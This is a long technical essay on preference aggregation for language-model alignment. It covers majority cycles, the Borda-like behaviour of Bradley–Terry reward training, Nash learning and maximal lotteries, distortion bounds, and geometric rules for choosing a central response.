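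The internet polls are the exception, and their size probably explains much of it. Those with a winner had an average of nine options and only 33 ballots. With so few voters, chance creates more cycles and also ties, which can leave a poll without a strict winner even when there is no cycle.

The two American cycles each depended on one very close contest. In a 2021 Minneapolis city council election with about 10,000 voters, Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. In a 2022 Oakland school board election, the margins were 557, 299 and 46. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) points out that Minneapolis voters couldn't rank all five candidates, and that the cycle might have disappeared if they could. It describes the Oakland cycle as the first documented case in which voters could give a complete ranking and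 still no candidate beat all the others.

Cycles are more common when the "voters" are not an electorate. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) analyses a mixed collection that includes cycling and motor races. In that collection, 86% of cases had a strict Condorcet winner, and another 8% had an option that no other beat. The remaining 6% must contain cycles, because if every option on a finite list loses to another, following the defeats eventually leads back to an earlier option. For rankings of cities, the figures were 37%, 28% and 35%.

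Random-ranking models also overstate how often other voting paradoxes occur. *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections* (2024) studies elections in which a losing candidate would have won if additional voters had taken part and ranked that candidate last. It finds fewer real cases than such models predict and notes that the models tend to give upper bounds.

### Committees that can propose anything

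Committees in laboratory experiments come closer to McKelvey's assumptions than elections do, because their members, unlike voters, can add a new option that would beat the current winner.

*Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (Fiorina and Plott, 1978) reports the best-known series of experiments. In this line of research, as described in *Aspiration Models of Committee Decision Making* (Grofman and Godfrey, 2014), five people choose a point in a plane by majority vote, and any of them can propose an alternative to the current point. Fiorina and Plott's committees settled close to an unbeaten point when there was one. When there wasn't, the outcomes still clustered, and none of the theories that Fiorina and Plott tested explained why. Committees playing for small payments behaved quite differently.

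The uncovered set later turned out to be a better predictor. Each of its members beats every other response by majority, either directly or through one intermediate response. *The uncovered set and its applications* (Bianco, Kam and colleagues, 2017) reports that 12 of the 15 outcomes in Fiorina and Plott's series without an unbeaten point fell inside this set. It also summarises 103 newer sessions, in which each participant received an ideal point and earned less money the further the final outcome was from it. Voting began at a point that could be improved for everyone. A randomly chosen participant made a proposal, and the group voted on it and then on whether to stop.

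| Group | Sessions | Outcomes in the uncovered set | Including near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people, large uncovered set | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 people, small uncovered set | 28 | 17 | 21 |
| 35 people, first arrangement | 25 | 10 | 16 |
| 35 people, second arrangement | 22 | 10 | 13 |

The second row is the most informative because its uncovered set contained 61% of the outcomes while making up only 18% of the Pareto set, the points where no change would suit everyone. In the first row, the uncovered set made up 64% of the Pareto set, so it could more easily contain a large share of the outcomes. *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule* (Bianco, Lynch and colleagues, 2008) describes outcomes as lying overwhelmingly in or near the uncovered set, but in the larger groups fewer than half were strictly inside it.

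These results are evidence against the idea that majority decisions end up just anywhere in the space, but they don't establish what limits the outcomes. Grofman and Godfrey note that another theory, which predicts that committees stop at points few alternatives can beat, fits the older experiments equally well. Both theories account for about 90% of outcomes. Participants may also care about fairness, which would draw them towards the middle without any strategic calculation.

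Most of these committees made only one decision. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016), committees with fixed preferences made repeated decisions under two of Fiorina and Plott's arrangements. Over time the outcomes moved away from the unbeaten point, even though it still existed. The existence of such a point made no noticeable difference to how people behaved. Repeatedly updating a model resembles this experiment more than Fiorina and Plott's original.

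### People who judge language models

It is much harder to establish how often majority cycles occur among people who judge language-model responses. Liu and colleagues argue that cycles are highly probable, but they derive this from the random-ranking models, and their real-world example is a study of Danish voters.

Standard training data can't show how often majority cycles occur. Xiao, Shi and colleagues explain in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) that developers usually pay for one label per comparison, because a second would double the cost. Each response in a pair is then recorded as having either 0% or 100% support, whatever the wider population thinks.

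Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them C, B, A. A majority prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, so there is no majority cycle. But if a different person labels each pair, the three labels form a cycle 24% of the time. In a population with a true cycle, where each response beats the next by two to one, they form a cycle 33% of the time. One set of three labels therefore gives very little evidence about which population it came from.

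Having the same person label all three pairs creates the opposite problem, because a consistent annotator never produces a cycle, even if the population's majority preferences form one. Xiao and colleagues quote a well-known procedure in which an annotator ranks between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The resulting 6 to 36 comparisons all come from one person's ranking.

A proper measurement would have many people judge every pair in the same set of responses. Five responses make ten pairs, and detecting a 55% majority on each pair takes about 400 judgments, as noted earlier, so a single prompt would need about 4,000. Chatbot Arena has far more votes in total, but its users write their own prompts and rarely see the same responses. Online deliberations, in which many participants rate a shared list of statements, are a more promising source, although the statements are written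 by people rather than language models.

Small panels would exaggerate how often cycles occur. Three annotators who rank three responses at random form a cycle 5.6% of the time, even if the population is evenly split on every pair. Pairwise percentages alone don't determine how large this error is. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) compares a population in which all six rankings are equally common with one split evenly between two opposite rankings. Every pair is tied at 50% in both, but a panel of three from the second population can never form a cycle, because at least two members share a ranking.

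Many developers now use a language model to judge responses. If a single AI judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it is inconsistent, and the developer may be able to fix this by repeating the comparisons, swapping the order in which the responses appear or stating the criteria more clearly. None of this would remove a population cycle, in which each person is consistent but people disagree with one another. A high cycle rate in a judge's verdicts is therefore no evidence of cycles in users' majority preferences, which could exist even if the judge's verdicts had none.

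### From short menus to open-ended search

The chaos theorems imply that when no response is unbeaten, cycles exist somewhere in the space, but they don't tell us how often a short list contains one. Three responses that form a cycle still form one if each is moved by a small enough amount. A long enough list of responses drawn from the whole space will therefore almost certainly include a cycle. Liu and colleagues reach the same conclusion without geometry.

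In the spatial calculation for the single normal cloud in a plane, a random list needs about 30 responses for 1,000 users, or about 310 for a million, to contain one cyclic group of three on average. An election with six candidates is well short of these lengths, but a developer who samples hundreds of responses to a prompt may reach them.

With a million users in a single cloud, such cycles hardly matter because the votes would be nearly tied. If users form three clusters, much shorter lists can contain cycles, and the majorities can be large. The election surveys suggest that national electorates rarely behave like this when they choose between parties, but parties choose their positions to win votes, and voters have years to place them on familiar scales. Neither is true when users disagree about how a model should discuss a medical diagnosis.

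Optimisation also differs from an election because new options can be added after each vote to beat the winner, even by a small margin. A training process that rewards a model for beating its current responses does this in effect, and can repeat it thousands of times. As the responses improve, they also crowd into the region where votes are closest and cycles are most likely. A large set of random drafts could therefore have a clear winner at the start of training, while the same model's later drafts have none.

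Other features of language models make cycling less likely. Drafts from one model may differ mainly in a single respect, such as length, in which case the median user decides between them. Training with one fixed reward function can't cycle, because the scores put every response in a single order. But that order may contradict some of the majority's preferences, and it must do so if those preferences form a cycle.

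## What do existing training methods select when users disagree?

Standard reward-model training ranks responses by Borda score, which is the average share of users who prefer a response to a randomly drawn rival. Even when users lie on a line, this ranking can put the median user's favourite second. Training on majority-voted labels and Nash learning, a newer method, both select a Condorcet winner if there is one, but they behave differently when there isn't.

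### From the logistic loss to the Borda score

Fix a prompt, and let $D(y)$ be the probability that the developer draws response $y$ for a comparison. Let $P(y\succ z)$ be the share of all users' choices between $y$ and $z$ that go to $y$. Suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons and the reward model is unrestricted, meaning that it can give every response any score. Bradley–Terry training then minimises

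$$L(r) = -\sum_{y,z} D(y)\,D(z)\,P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

Differentiating with respect to the reward of one response gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\sum_z D(z)\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)-P(y\succ z)\Big]$$

At the minimum this is zero for every response, so

$$\sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \sum_z D(z)\,P(y\succ z)$$

The right side is the Borda score of $y$, with a draw against itself counted as half a win. The left side is the fitted model's prediction of that score. The fitted model therefore gets every response's average win rate right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. The left side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

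The average Borda score, weighted by $D$, is always ½. A Condorcet winner scores more than ½, so training can't rank it last, and a response that loses to every other response scores less than ½, so training can't rank it first.

### Missing the median on a line

Suppose 55% of users have their ideal point at 0 and 45% at 2.6, and a model has written responses at 0, 1 and 5. The users at 2.6 are 2.6, 1.6 and 2.4 away from the three responses, so they rank them 1, 5, 0. If the developer compares every pair equally often and users make no mistakes, the results are:

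| Response | Share preferring it to 0 | to 1 | to 5 | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0 |
| 1 | 45% | | 100% | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 45% | 0% | | 0.225 | −0.99 |

The response at 0 is the median user's favourite, and a majority of users prefer it to each of the other two. But the response at 1 gets the highest reward, because every user prefers it to the response at 5. The fitted model predicts that 63% of users prefer the response at 1 to the response at 0, when only 45% do.

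The next stage of training can magnify this error. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original model's probability of writing $y$, the best policy under the usual penalty for drifting from that model writes $y$ with probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)}$, where $k$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the original model writes the three responses equally often, the trained model writes the response at 1 about 55% of the time with $k=1$ and more than 99% of the time with $k=10$.

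Whether this outcome is bad depends on the measure. The response at 1 has a lower average squared distance from users than the response at 0 (1.70 against 3.04), but a slightly higher average distance (1.27 against 1.17). Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over strong but narrower support, and mention the usual criticism that it rewards bland responses.

Noisy choices can favour the response at 1 even in a direct comparison with the response at 0. Under the noisy choice model from the first section, with satisfaction measured by squared distance, users at 0 choose response 0 over response 1 only 73% of the time, while users at 2.6 choose response 1 more than 98% of the time. Response 1 then gets about 59% of the pooled choices. Any method that uses only pooled choices will treat response 1 as the majority's favourite, although 55% of users prefer response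 0.

### How the choice of rivals changes the ranking

If users choose without error, the response at 1 gets a higher reward than the response at 0 only if the response at 5 makes up more than 10% of the drafts in the comparisons. No user ranks the response at 5 first, and every user prefers the response at 1 to it. But if a developer increases the share of drafts at 5 from 5% to 15%, the top-ranked response changes from the one at 0 to the one at 1.

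The effect doesn't depend on having only three responses. Suppose users' ideal lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let $g$ be the density of the drafts' lengths and $G(y)$ the share of drafts shorter than $y$. As $y$ increases, its Borda score changes at the rate

$$g(y)(1-2y)+\tfrac12\big(1-2G(y)\big)$$

The first term is zero at the median user's ideal length, and the second is zero at the median length of the drafts. The highest-scoring length therefore lies between the two medians. If longer drafts are more common, with $g(y)=2y$, the median draft has length 0.71 and the top-ranked response has length 0.57, although the median user wants 0.5. A model that tends to write long drafts would shift its own reward model towards longer answers.

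Paraphrases have a similar effect, because several versions of one answer count as several rivals. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and co-authors that weights each response by the share of the response space closest to it, so near-copies share one weight. If the response space in the earlier example runs from 0 to 5, the response at 5 has a weight of 40%, and it and its paraphrases would together have about the same weight. The response at 1 would still rank first, but adding paraphrases could no longer cause this. The correction requires a reliable measure of distance between responses, and the result depends on the measure the developer uses.

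### When the labels come from a majority

Xiao and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that Bradley–Terry training does rank a Condorcet winner first. Their proof assumes the single label per pair described earlier, which makes every recorded percentage 0 or 100. A response's Borda score then depends only on how many comparisons it wins, so a response that wins all of them comes first.

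This guarantee applies to the winner among the labels, which may not be the population's winner. In the example with responses at 0, 1 and 5, suppose a different random user labels each pair. The response at 0 wins both its comparisons only 30% of the time, and the response at 1 wins both its comparisons 45% of the time. In the remaining 25% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three responses get the same reward. A reward model also shares parameters across prompts, so if it fits one-off labels from many similar prompts together, it will probably learn something close to the population's percentages, which would bring back the Borda ranking.

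If several annotators judge each pair, the developer can replace their votes with one label, the majority's choice. Xiao and colleagues show that unrestricted Bradley–Terry training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of rivals they beat. In the example, 0 beats two rivals, 1 beats one and 5 beats none, so the ranking is the same as the median user's. A Condorcet winner stays first even if the developer samples some responses more often than others. If three responses form a majority cycle, however, they tie only if the developer samples them equally.

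The panels also have to be large enough to reflect the population. If 55% of users prefer one of two responses, the majority of a panel of five random users will prefer it about 59% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 101 about 84% of the time.

### Linear reward models can overrule everyone

An unrestricted reward model never ranks $y$ below $z$ if every user prefers $y$ to $z$, because $y$ also does at least as well as $z$ against every other response. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this guarantee can fail when the reward has to be a weighted sum of a response's features.

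In a version of their example, responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and their near-copies $a'$, $b'$ and $c'$ have features (1.9, 1), (0.9, 1) and (−0.1, 0.05). Two-thirds of users rank the six responses $a, a', b, b', c', c$ from best to worst, and the other third rank them $c', c, b', b, a', a$. Every user prefers $c'$ to $c$. Each group's ranking fits its own linear reward exactly, with weights of (1, 4) for the majority and (−1, 0) for the minority. But Bradley–Terry training on everyone's comparisons gives weights of about (0.42, 0.09), so $c'$ scores −0.04, below $c$ at 0.

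The mistake comes from the larger feature differences among $a$, $b$ and $c$. Fitting those comparisons requires a positive weight on the first feature, which $c'$ has slightly less of than $c$. The unanimous comparison hardly affects the fit because the two responses have such similar features. The fitted reward also contradicts the majority ranking, which a linear reward could have reproduced. Ge and colleagues prove that a broad class of convex loss functions, including the logistic loss, can fail in both ways.

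Majority labels only partly solve this problem. They can make a linear model follow the majority ranking whenever some linear reward fits it, but Ge and colleagues show that no linear rule can always respect unanimity if it uses only which side won each vote. Ge and colleagues propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top, giving each position to the first remaining response in Copeland order that a linear reward could place there without overruling a unanimous preference.

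More flexible rewards don't remove the difficulty. A linear reward on a single feature can't have a peak, so among responses at 0, 1 and 2 it can't rank the middle one first. Adding the square of the feature allows a peak. But Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, report a 2026 proof by Hollender and Kraiczy that training can still contradict unanimous and majority preferences when the reward is a polynomial of limited degree. If comparisons are spread evenly over all directions in feature space, training respects unanimous preferences but can still contradict the majority ranking.

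Nasipuri and colleagues instead add a separate correction to each response's linear score and calculate the smallest total correction that satisfies both requirements. If majority preferences form cycles, they drop enough majority results to break the cycles. The corrections can't extend to responses outside the data, so the deployed reward must still be linear. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On data from an online deliberation, the linear reward from this version contradicted 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than one from ordinary linear Bradley–Terry training.

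These theorems show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Ge and colleagues also treat the features as fixed, whereas many developers train them together with the final linear layer.

### Nash learning as a two-player game

Nash learning from human feedback does without a single reward. It estimates the probability that users prefer one response to another, and trains a policy to do well in a game. Two players each choose a probability distribution over responses, and each submits one response drawn from it. The first player's payoff is the margin between the two responses,

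$$M(y,z)=P(y\succ z)-P(z\succ y)$$

and the second player's payoff is minus this amount. The players have the same options, so neither can guarantee an average payoff above zero. For any finite list of responses, von Neumann's minimax theorem says that some distribution guarantees at least zero against every opponent. This is a maximal lottery, a distribution that no other distribution beats on average.

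If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only maximal lottery, because any distribution that sometimes plays another response loses to it on average. Nash learning therefore selects the response at 0 in the earlier example, provided users choose without error. Liu and colleagues prove that if there is no Condorcet winner and there are no ties, the solution mixes at least three responses. It can't mix just two, because one would beat the other and the players would have no reason to play the loser.

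Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. For a distribution with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$, the average margin against A is $(p_C-p_B)/3$, which must not be negative. The same condition for B and C gives

$$p_C\ge p_B,\qquad p_A\ge p_C,\qquad p_B\ge p_A$$

so all three probabilities are one third.

If the margins differ, each response's probability is proportional to the margin of the contest between the other two. For the Minneapolis cycle from the previous section, with margins of 225, 73 and 15 votes, the maximal lottery gives Worlobah a probability of 72% (225/313), Arab 23% and Gordon 5%. Worlobah gets the largest share despite having the narrowest win, over Arab, because Arab beats Gordon too heavily for those two to share most of the probability.

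Developers can't calculate the solution directly for an open-ended model because it has too many possible responses. Instead, they train a policy against opponents generated from its earlier versions, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The penalised game has a unique equilibrium.

### Two candidates in a preference space

Political scientists had studied this game as a model of elections. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium and Deep Covering in Multidimensional Electoral Competition* (Duggan and Jackson, 2005) sets out the standard version, in which two candidates choose positions in a space at the same time and each voter votes for the candidate they prefer. If the positions are responses and the candidates maximise their lead in votes, their payoffs are $M(y,z)$. When the space has several dimensions, there is usually no unbeaten position, and any equilibrium then requires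 randomisation.

McKelvey claimed in 1986 that candidates would then choose only positions in the uncovered set. Banks, Duggan and Le Breton (2002) proved this in *Bounds for Mixed Strategy Equilibria and the Spatial Model of Elections*, including for games with infinitely many positions. For a finite list of responses, the argument is short. Suppose an equilibrium policy $\pi$ sometimes plays $y$, and that $x$ covers $y$ in the sense that

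$$M(x,y)>0 \quad\text{and}\quad M(x,z)\ge M(y,z)\ \text{for every } z$$

In equilibrium, $y$ has an average payoff of zero against $\pi$. The payoff of $x$ is at least as high as that of $y$ against every response, and strictly higher when $\pi$ plays $y$, so $x$ would have a positive average payoff against $\pi$. This contradicts the assumption that $\pi$ is an equilibrium.

If candidates care only about winning, $M$ is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, and the condition above is the ordinary covering relation. The yolk then limits how far apart the equilibrium responses can be. In the earlier single cloud of a million users, they all lie within about 0.02 of the centre, so randomising among them would make no noticeable difference. With three clusters, the limit is about 4.9. *Symmetric Spatial Games Without Majority Rule Equilibria* likewise finds that candidates' mixed strategies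 typically stay in a small part of the space when preferences have continuous densities.

Nash learning takes into account the size of each win, and Duggan and Jackson point out that players who count votes can choose different mixed strategies from players who count only wins. Suppose Y beats Z, Z beats W, and W beats both Y and X, all by 60% to 40%, while X beats Y and Z by 51% to 49%. X covers Y in the ordinary sense, because it beats both Y and Z, the only response that Y beats. Players who count only wins choose X, Z and W with equal probability. Players who count votes replace X with Y, because Y beats Z by a much larger margin than X does.

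So a maximal lottery can include a response outside the ordinary uncovered set, and the limits based on the yolk don't automatically apply to Nash learning. The argument with margins still rules out any response that is worse than some other response for every user. If every point is feasible and users judge by distance, the lottery therefore stays within the convex hull of their ideal points.

### How much average satisfaction each method can lose

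Comparison data alone doesn't always determine which response gives users the most satisfaction on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss by a method's *distortion*, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest average satisfaction any policy could achieve to the average satisfaction under the method's policy. They assume that each user's satisfaction with each response, $u_i(y)$, is between 0 and 1, and that the user prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u_i(y)-u_i(z)))$. Users choose more consistently when $\beta$ is larger.

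Suppose $\beta=10$. One response gives 1% of users a satisfaction of 1 and everyone else 0. Each of many other responses gives that 1% nothing and everyone else about 0.002. The 1% almost always choose the first response over any other, while the remaining 99% choose against it slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so every pair is tied at 50%, and a method that uses only pooled choices can't identify the first response. Its average satisfaction is 0.01, five times that of any other, but a method that picks at random from a long list will almost always miss it.

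Nash learning never does worse than this example, however many responses there are. For any two satisfaction levels $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma\big(\beta(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12\ \le\ \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,u-c\,v,\qquad c=\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12$$

This holds because the curve's slope is never more than $\beta/4$, and because between 0 and 1 the curve $\sigma(\beta v)-\tfrac12$ lies above the straight line joining its ends. Let $U(\pi)$ be the average satisfaction under the Nash policy and $U(y^*)$ that of the best response. The Nash policy wins at least half the comparisons with $y^*$, so averaging the inequality over users and over the policy's responses gives $0\le\frac{\beta}{4}U(\pi)-c\,U(y^*)$, and therefore

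$$\frac{U(y^*)}{U(\pi)}\ \le\ \frac{\beta}{4c}=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

For $\beta=10$ this is 5.0, the same as in the example. No method can guarantee a lower ratio if each user contributes only one comparison.

The highest Borda score only ensures that a response does well against a typical rival, and the best response may be far from typical. Applying the inequality once to the average rival and once to the best response gives a limit equal to the square of the one above, or about 25 for $\beta=10$. The table shows the results that Gölz and colleagues prove for large $\beta$. (They also cover direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which skips the separate reward model and has the same distortion as RLHF in their analysis.)

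| | No limit on drifting | Policy must stay near the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | about $\beta/2$ | about $\beta/2$ |
| RLHF | between about $\beta$ and a multiple of $\beta^2$ | can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |
| Best possible with one comparison per user | about $\beta/2$ | about $\beta/2$ |

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, attributes the exponential loss to comparing responses that the original model would rarely write. It studies RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards. If the compared responses come from the original model, the distortion is at most a constant multiple of $\beta$, which is the best possible rate. If they come from elsewhere, the distortion in a typical case grows in proportion to $\beta B$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $B$ limits how far the two distributions' log probabilities differ.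 The two papers, which share Haghtalab as an author, make a good case for comparing drafts from the model that the developer is about to train, and a weaker case for abandoning RLHF.

All these limits describe the worst case. In the example with responses at 0, 1 and 5, RLHF's choice has a lower average squared distance from users than the majority's favourite. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that Nash learning's guarantee also covers only the average over the whole population and doesn't extend to subgroups. Learning a separate lottery for every combination of $K$ overlapping groups could require up to $2^K$ lotteries, with little data for some of them.

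### A lottery or one predictable response

When three responses form a cycle, always choosing one of them favours the users who like it, while a lottery treats the three symmetrically. No other policy would win a majority of comparisons against the lottery on average. Variety can also be useful in itself, and Halpern and colleagues give creative work as an example.

The original objection still applies once the model has written a response, though, because whichever response it is, two-thirds of users would have preferred the same alternative. Randomising also leaves the developer without a fixed policy. If a model refuses a request one time in three, a user can keep asking until it answers, and the chance of three refusals in a row is under 4%. Two people who ask the same question about abortion could get answers with different slants, and neither could tell whether the difference was policy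 or an error.

A maximal lottery also doesn't reliably protect minorities. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider two responses with almost equal support. Without a penalty for drifting from the reference model, both RLHF and Nash learning always choose the response with slightly more support, so a tiny change in opinion can reverse the choice. The lottery's probabilities can also jump when majority preferences form a cycle. If eight Minneapolis voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had ranked Arab above Worlobah instead, Arab would have beaten both rivals, and Arab's probability in the maximal lottery would have risen from 23% to 100%.

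A lottery that gives each response a probability equal to the share of users who like it best would avoid these jumps, but a developer can't calculate it from pairwise percentages alone. The two populations in the previous section have identical pairwise percentages, though one has all six rankings equally common and the other is split between two opposite rankings. In the first, each response is the favourite of a third of users, but in the second, one response is nobody's favourite. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate which shares are consistent with the comparisons and build a policy from those. A developer with a personalised reward model could estimate each user's favourite directly.

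If everyone has to receive the same response, the developer can draw from the maximal lottery once, before release, and keep the result. The policy is then predictable for users, and each response in a symmetric cycle still has an equal chance of being drawn. This works best when the possible responses are close together, as in the single cloud. With three distant clusters, the draw would determine which users got a response far from what they wanted, possibly for years.

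## Which rules can pick one response from the users' ideal points?

A developer who has estimated everyone's ideal point can pick a central response without holding any votes, even when every response loses to some rival. But the centre can be defined in more than one way. For the three users at A = (4, 0), B = (0, 3) and C = (0, 0), four common rules pick four different responses. The last column shows each rule's choice if A's ideal point moves to (40, 0).

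| Rule | Choice | What it minimises | Total distance | Total squared distance | Choice after A moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1.33, 1) | Total squared distance | 6.92 | 16.7 | (13.33, 1) |
| Geometric median | (0.70, 0.75) | Total distance | 6.77 | 18.1 | (0.86, 1.38) |
| Yolk centre | (1, 1) | Largest distance to a median line | 6.81 | 17.0 | (1.44, 1.44) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (0, 0) | Total distance measured along the axes | 7.00 | 25.0 | (0, 0) |

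The total distances differ by only about 3%, but the rules treat individual users very differently. The coordinate-wise median is C's ideal point, while the mean is 1.67 away from it. Majority votes don't settle the choice either, because the yolk centre beats the other three responses by two votes to one but loses to (1.6, 1.8), and all four responses are minimax majority points.

### What each rule minimises

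Let $\bar a$ be the mean of the ideal points. The deviations from $\bar a$ add up to zero, so for any response $y$

$$\sum_i \lVert y-a_i\rVert^2=\sum_i\lVert \bar a-a_i\rVert^2+n\lVert y-\bar a\rVert^2$$

The first term on the right is the same for every response, so ranking responses by total squared distance is the same as ranking them by distance from the mean. The best response on a short list is therefore the one nearest the mean.

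The geometric median minimises the total of the plain distances. A small step from $y$ shortens the distance to user $i$ fastest if it points straight at $a_i$, and the rate is the same however far away $a_i$ is. Each user in effect pulls on the response with a force of one. Unless the geometric median is itself a user's ideal point, these pulls cancel there:

$$\sum_i \frac{a_i-y}{\lVert a_i-y\rVert}=0$$

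Three pulls of equal strength cancel only at angles of 120° to one another, which for A, B and C happens at (0.70, 0.75).

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the users' ideal points on each axis separately. It minimises the total Manhattan distance to those points, because Manhattan distance is the sum of the distances along each axis and the median minimises each axis's total. If the yolk centre is chosen instead, no rival can be closer to more than half the users by more than the yolk's radius.

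### Outliers

Moving one user's ideal point by some distance moves the mean by $1/n$ of that distance, so there is no limit to how far one user can move the mean. In a population of a million, a single user has little effect, but if 1% of the ideal points are 100 units away in the same direction, they move the mean by one unit. PAL with a linear map limits this effect because no ideal point can lie outside the region spanned by the prototypes.

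A minority of users can't move any of the other three choices (the coordinate-wise median, the yolk centre and the geometric median) arbitrarily far. Suppose more than half the users are within a distance $R$ of some point. Then the median in every direction is also within $R$ of that point, measured along that direction, which bounds the coordinate-wise median and keeps the yolk centre within $2R$. The geometric median is bounded because, once the response is far enough away, the majority's pulls all point back in nearly the same direction and outweigh everyone else's.

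The drawback of this robustness is that if more than half the users share an ideal point, these three rules choose exactly that point, wherever the other users' points are. The mean still gives those users some influence. Ignoring distant ideal points makes sense if they are estimation errors or exaggerations, which the next section considers, but some of them may belong to a minority with unusual needs.

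### Could everyone prefer something else?

*How Many Freemasons Are There?* (Suzuki and Vetta, 2020) gives a geometric test for unanimous choices. A response is closest to every user's ideal point exactly when the convex hull of those points lies within the region closer to that response than to any other.

If every point is feasible, no rival is better for every user than a response inside the convex hull of their ideal points. Such a rival would have the whole hull on its side of the hyperplane halfway between the two responses, which is impossible because the hull includes the original response. If a response is outside the hull, the nearest point of the hull is better for every user, because it is closer to all their ideal points. By the same reasoning, if a developer has a list of drafts and picks the one nearest to some point in the hull, no other draft is better for every user.

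The mean is always in the convex hull of the users' ideal points, and so is the geometric median, which is an average that gives more weight to the points nearer to it. In a plane with an odd number of users, the yolk centre and the coordinate-wise median are also in the hull, because any two majorities share a member. For the coordinate-wise median, this means no direction leads from it towards every user at once.

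With three dimensions, the coordinate-wise median can pick a response that is farther from every user than another response is. Suppose one user wants one unit of humour, another wants one unit of background and a third wants one unit of examples, and each wants none of the other two qualities. The median on each axis is zero, so the rule picks a response with none of the three, at a distance of 1 from every user. A response with a third of a unit of each is 0.82 from every user. The argument about two majorities doesn't cover the yolk centre in three dimensions either, so a developer should check that it lies in the hull.

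### The choice of axes

The coordinate-wise median also depends on the direction of the axes. If we rotate the axes around C so that one is parallel to AB, then A is at −3.2 on that axis, C at 0 and B at 1.8, so the median is 0. The other axis points from C towards the earlier response Q, and the median on it is 2.4. The rule now picks Q, which is at (1.44, 1.92) in the original coordinates and beats (0, 0) by two votes to one.

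Other angles give other answers. If the axes turn anticlockwise by an angle $\theta$ between 0° and 90°, the choice is

$$t\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta),\qquad t=\min(4\cos\theta,\ 3\sin\theta)$$

At 45°, for example, the selected response is (1.5, 1.5). The rule selects C's favourite only with the original axes or a quarter turn of them. At every other angle, it selects a response that both A and B prefer to C's favourite.

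Rotating the axes can change the coordinate-wise median but doesn't affect the other three rules, which depend only on distances and hyperplanes. This is a serious problem in a learned space, because the comparisons used for training don't determine the rotation. If a developer rotates all the responses and ideal points together, every distance stays the same, and so does every prediction of PAL-A. Two training runs that started from different random numbers could therefore predict identical choices and still have different coordinate-wise medians.

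A convention can fix the axes. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), which fits a two-dimensional model to ratings of notes on the social network X, always uses the direction in which the notes' positions differ most as the first axis, so that separate runs are comparable. Applying the same convention to A, B and C would select (0.99, 1.73). The convention makes the answer reproducible, but it gives users no reason to accept this pair of axes over another.

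### Deciding one dimension at a time

Political scientists know the coordinate-wise median as the result of voting on one dimension at a time. Shepsle (1979) studied this procedure in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, in response to McKelvey's theorem. In his scheme, committees divide the work, each with jurisdiction over its own subject, and rules govern how the parent body may amend a committee's proposal. Shepsle called the result a structure-induced equilibrium because it comes from these arrangements together with people's preferences.

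Suppose one vote settles how detailed answers should be and another settles how formal. Squared distance is a sum of one term per axis, so a user's favourite level of detail doesn't depend on the level of formality. Preferences on each axis are single-peaked, so Black's theorem applies to each vote. The outcome for A, B and C is (0, 0). A majority still prefers Q, but Q changes both qualities at once, and the rules don't allow anyone to propose that. The outcome is stable only as long as people accept this restriction.

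Real preferences may also fail to split up this neatly. *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, points out that deciding criterion by criterion requires separable preferences, and that a very helpful answer may necessarily carry some risk of harm. Suppose a user with ideal point $(a_1,a_2)$ has dissatisfaction

$$(y_1-a_1)^2+(y_2-a_2)^2+2c\,(y_1-a_1)(y_2-a_2)$$

with $c$ between −1 and 1. Given a formality of $y_2$, this user's favourite level of detail is $a_1-c(y_2-a_2)$. Unless $c$ is zero, the vote on detail depends on the current level of formality, and voting on the two questions in the opposite order can produce a different response. Named qualities will often interact like this in a learned space, because the directions for "detailed" and "formal" need not be at right angles.

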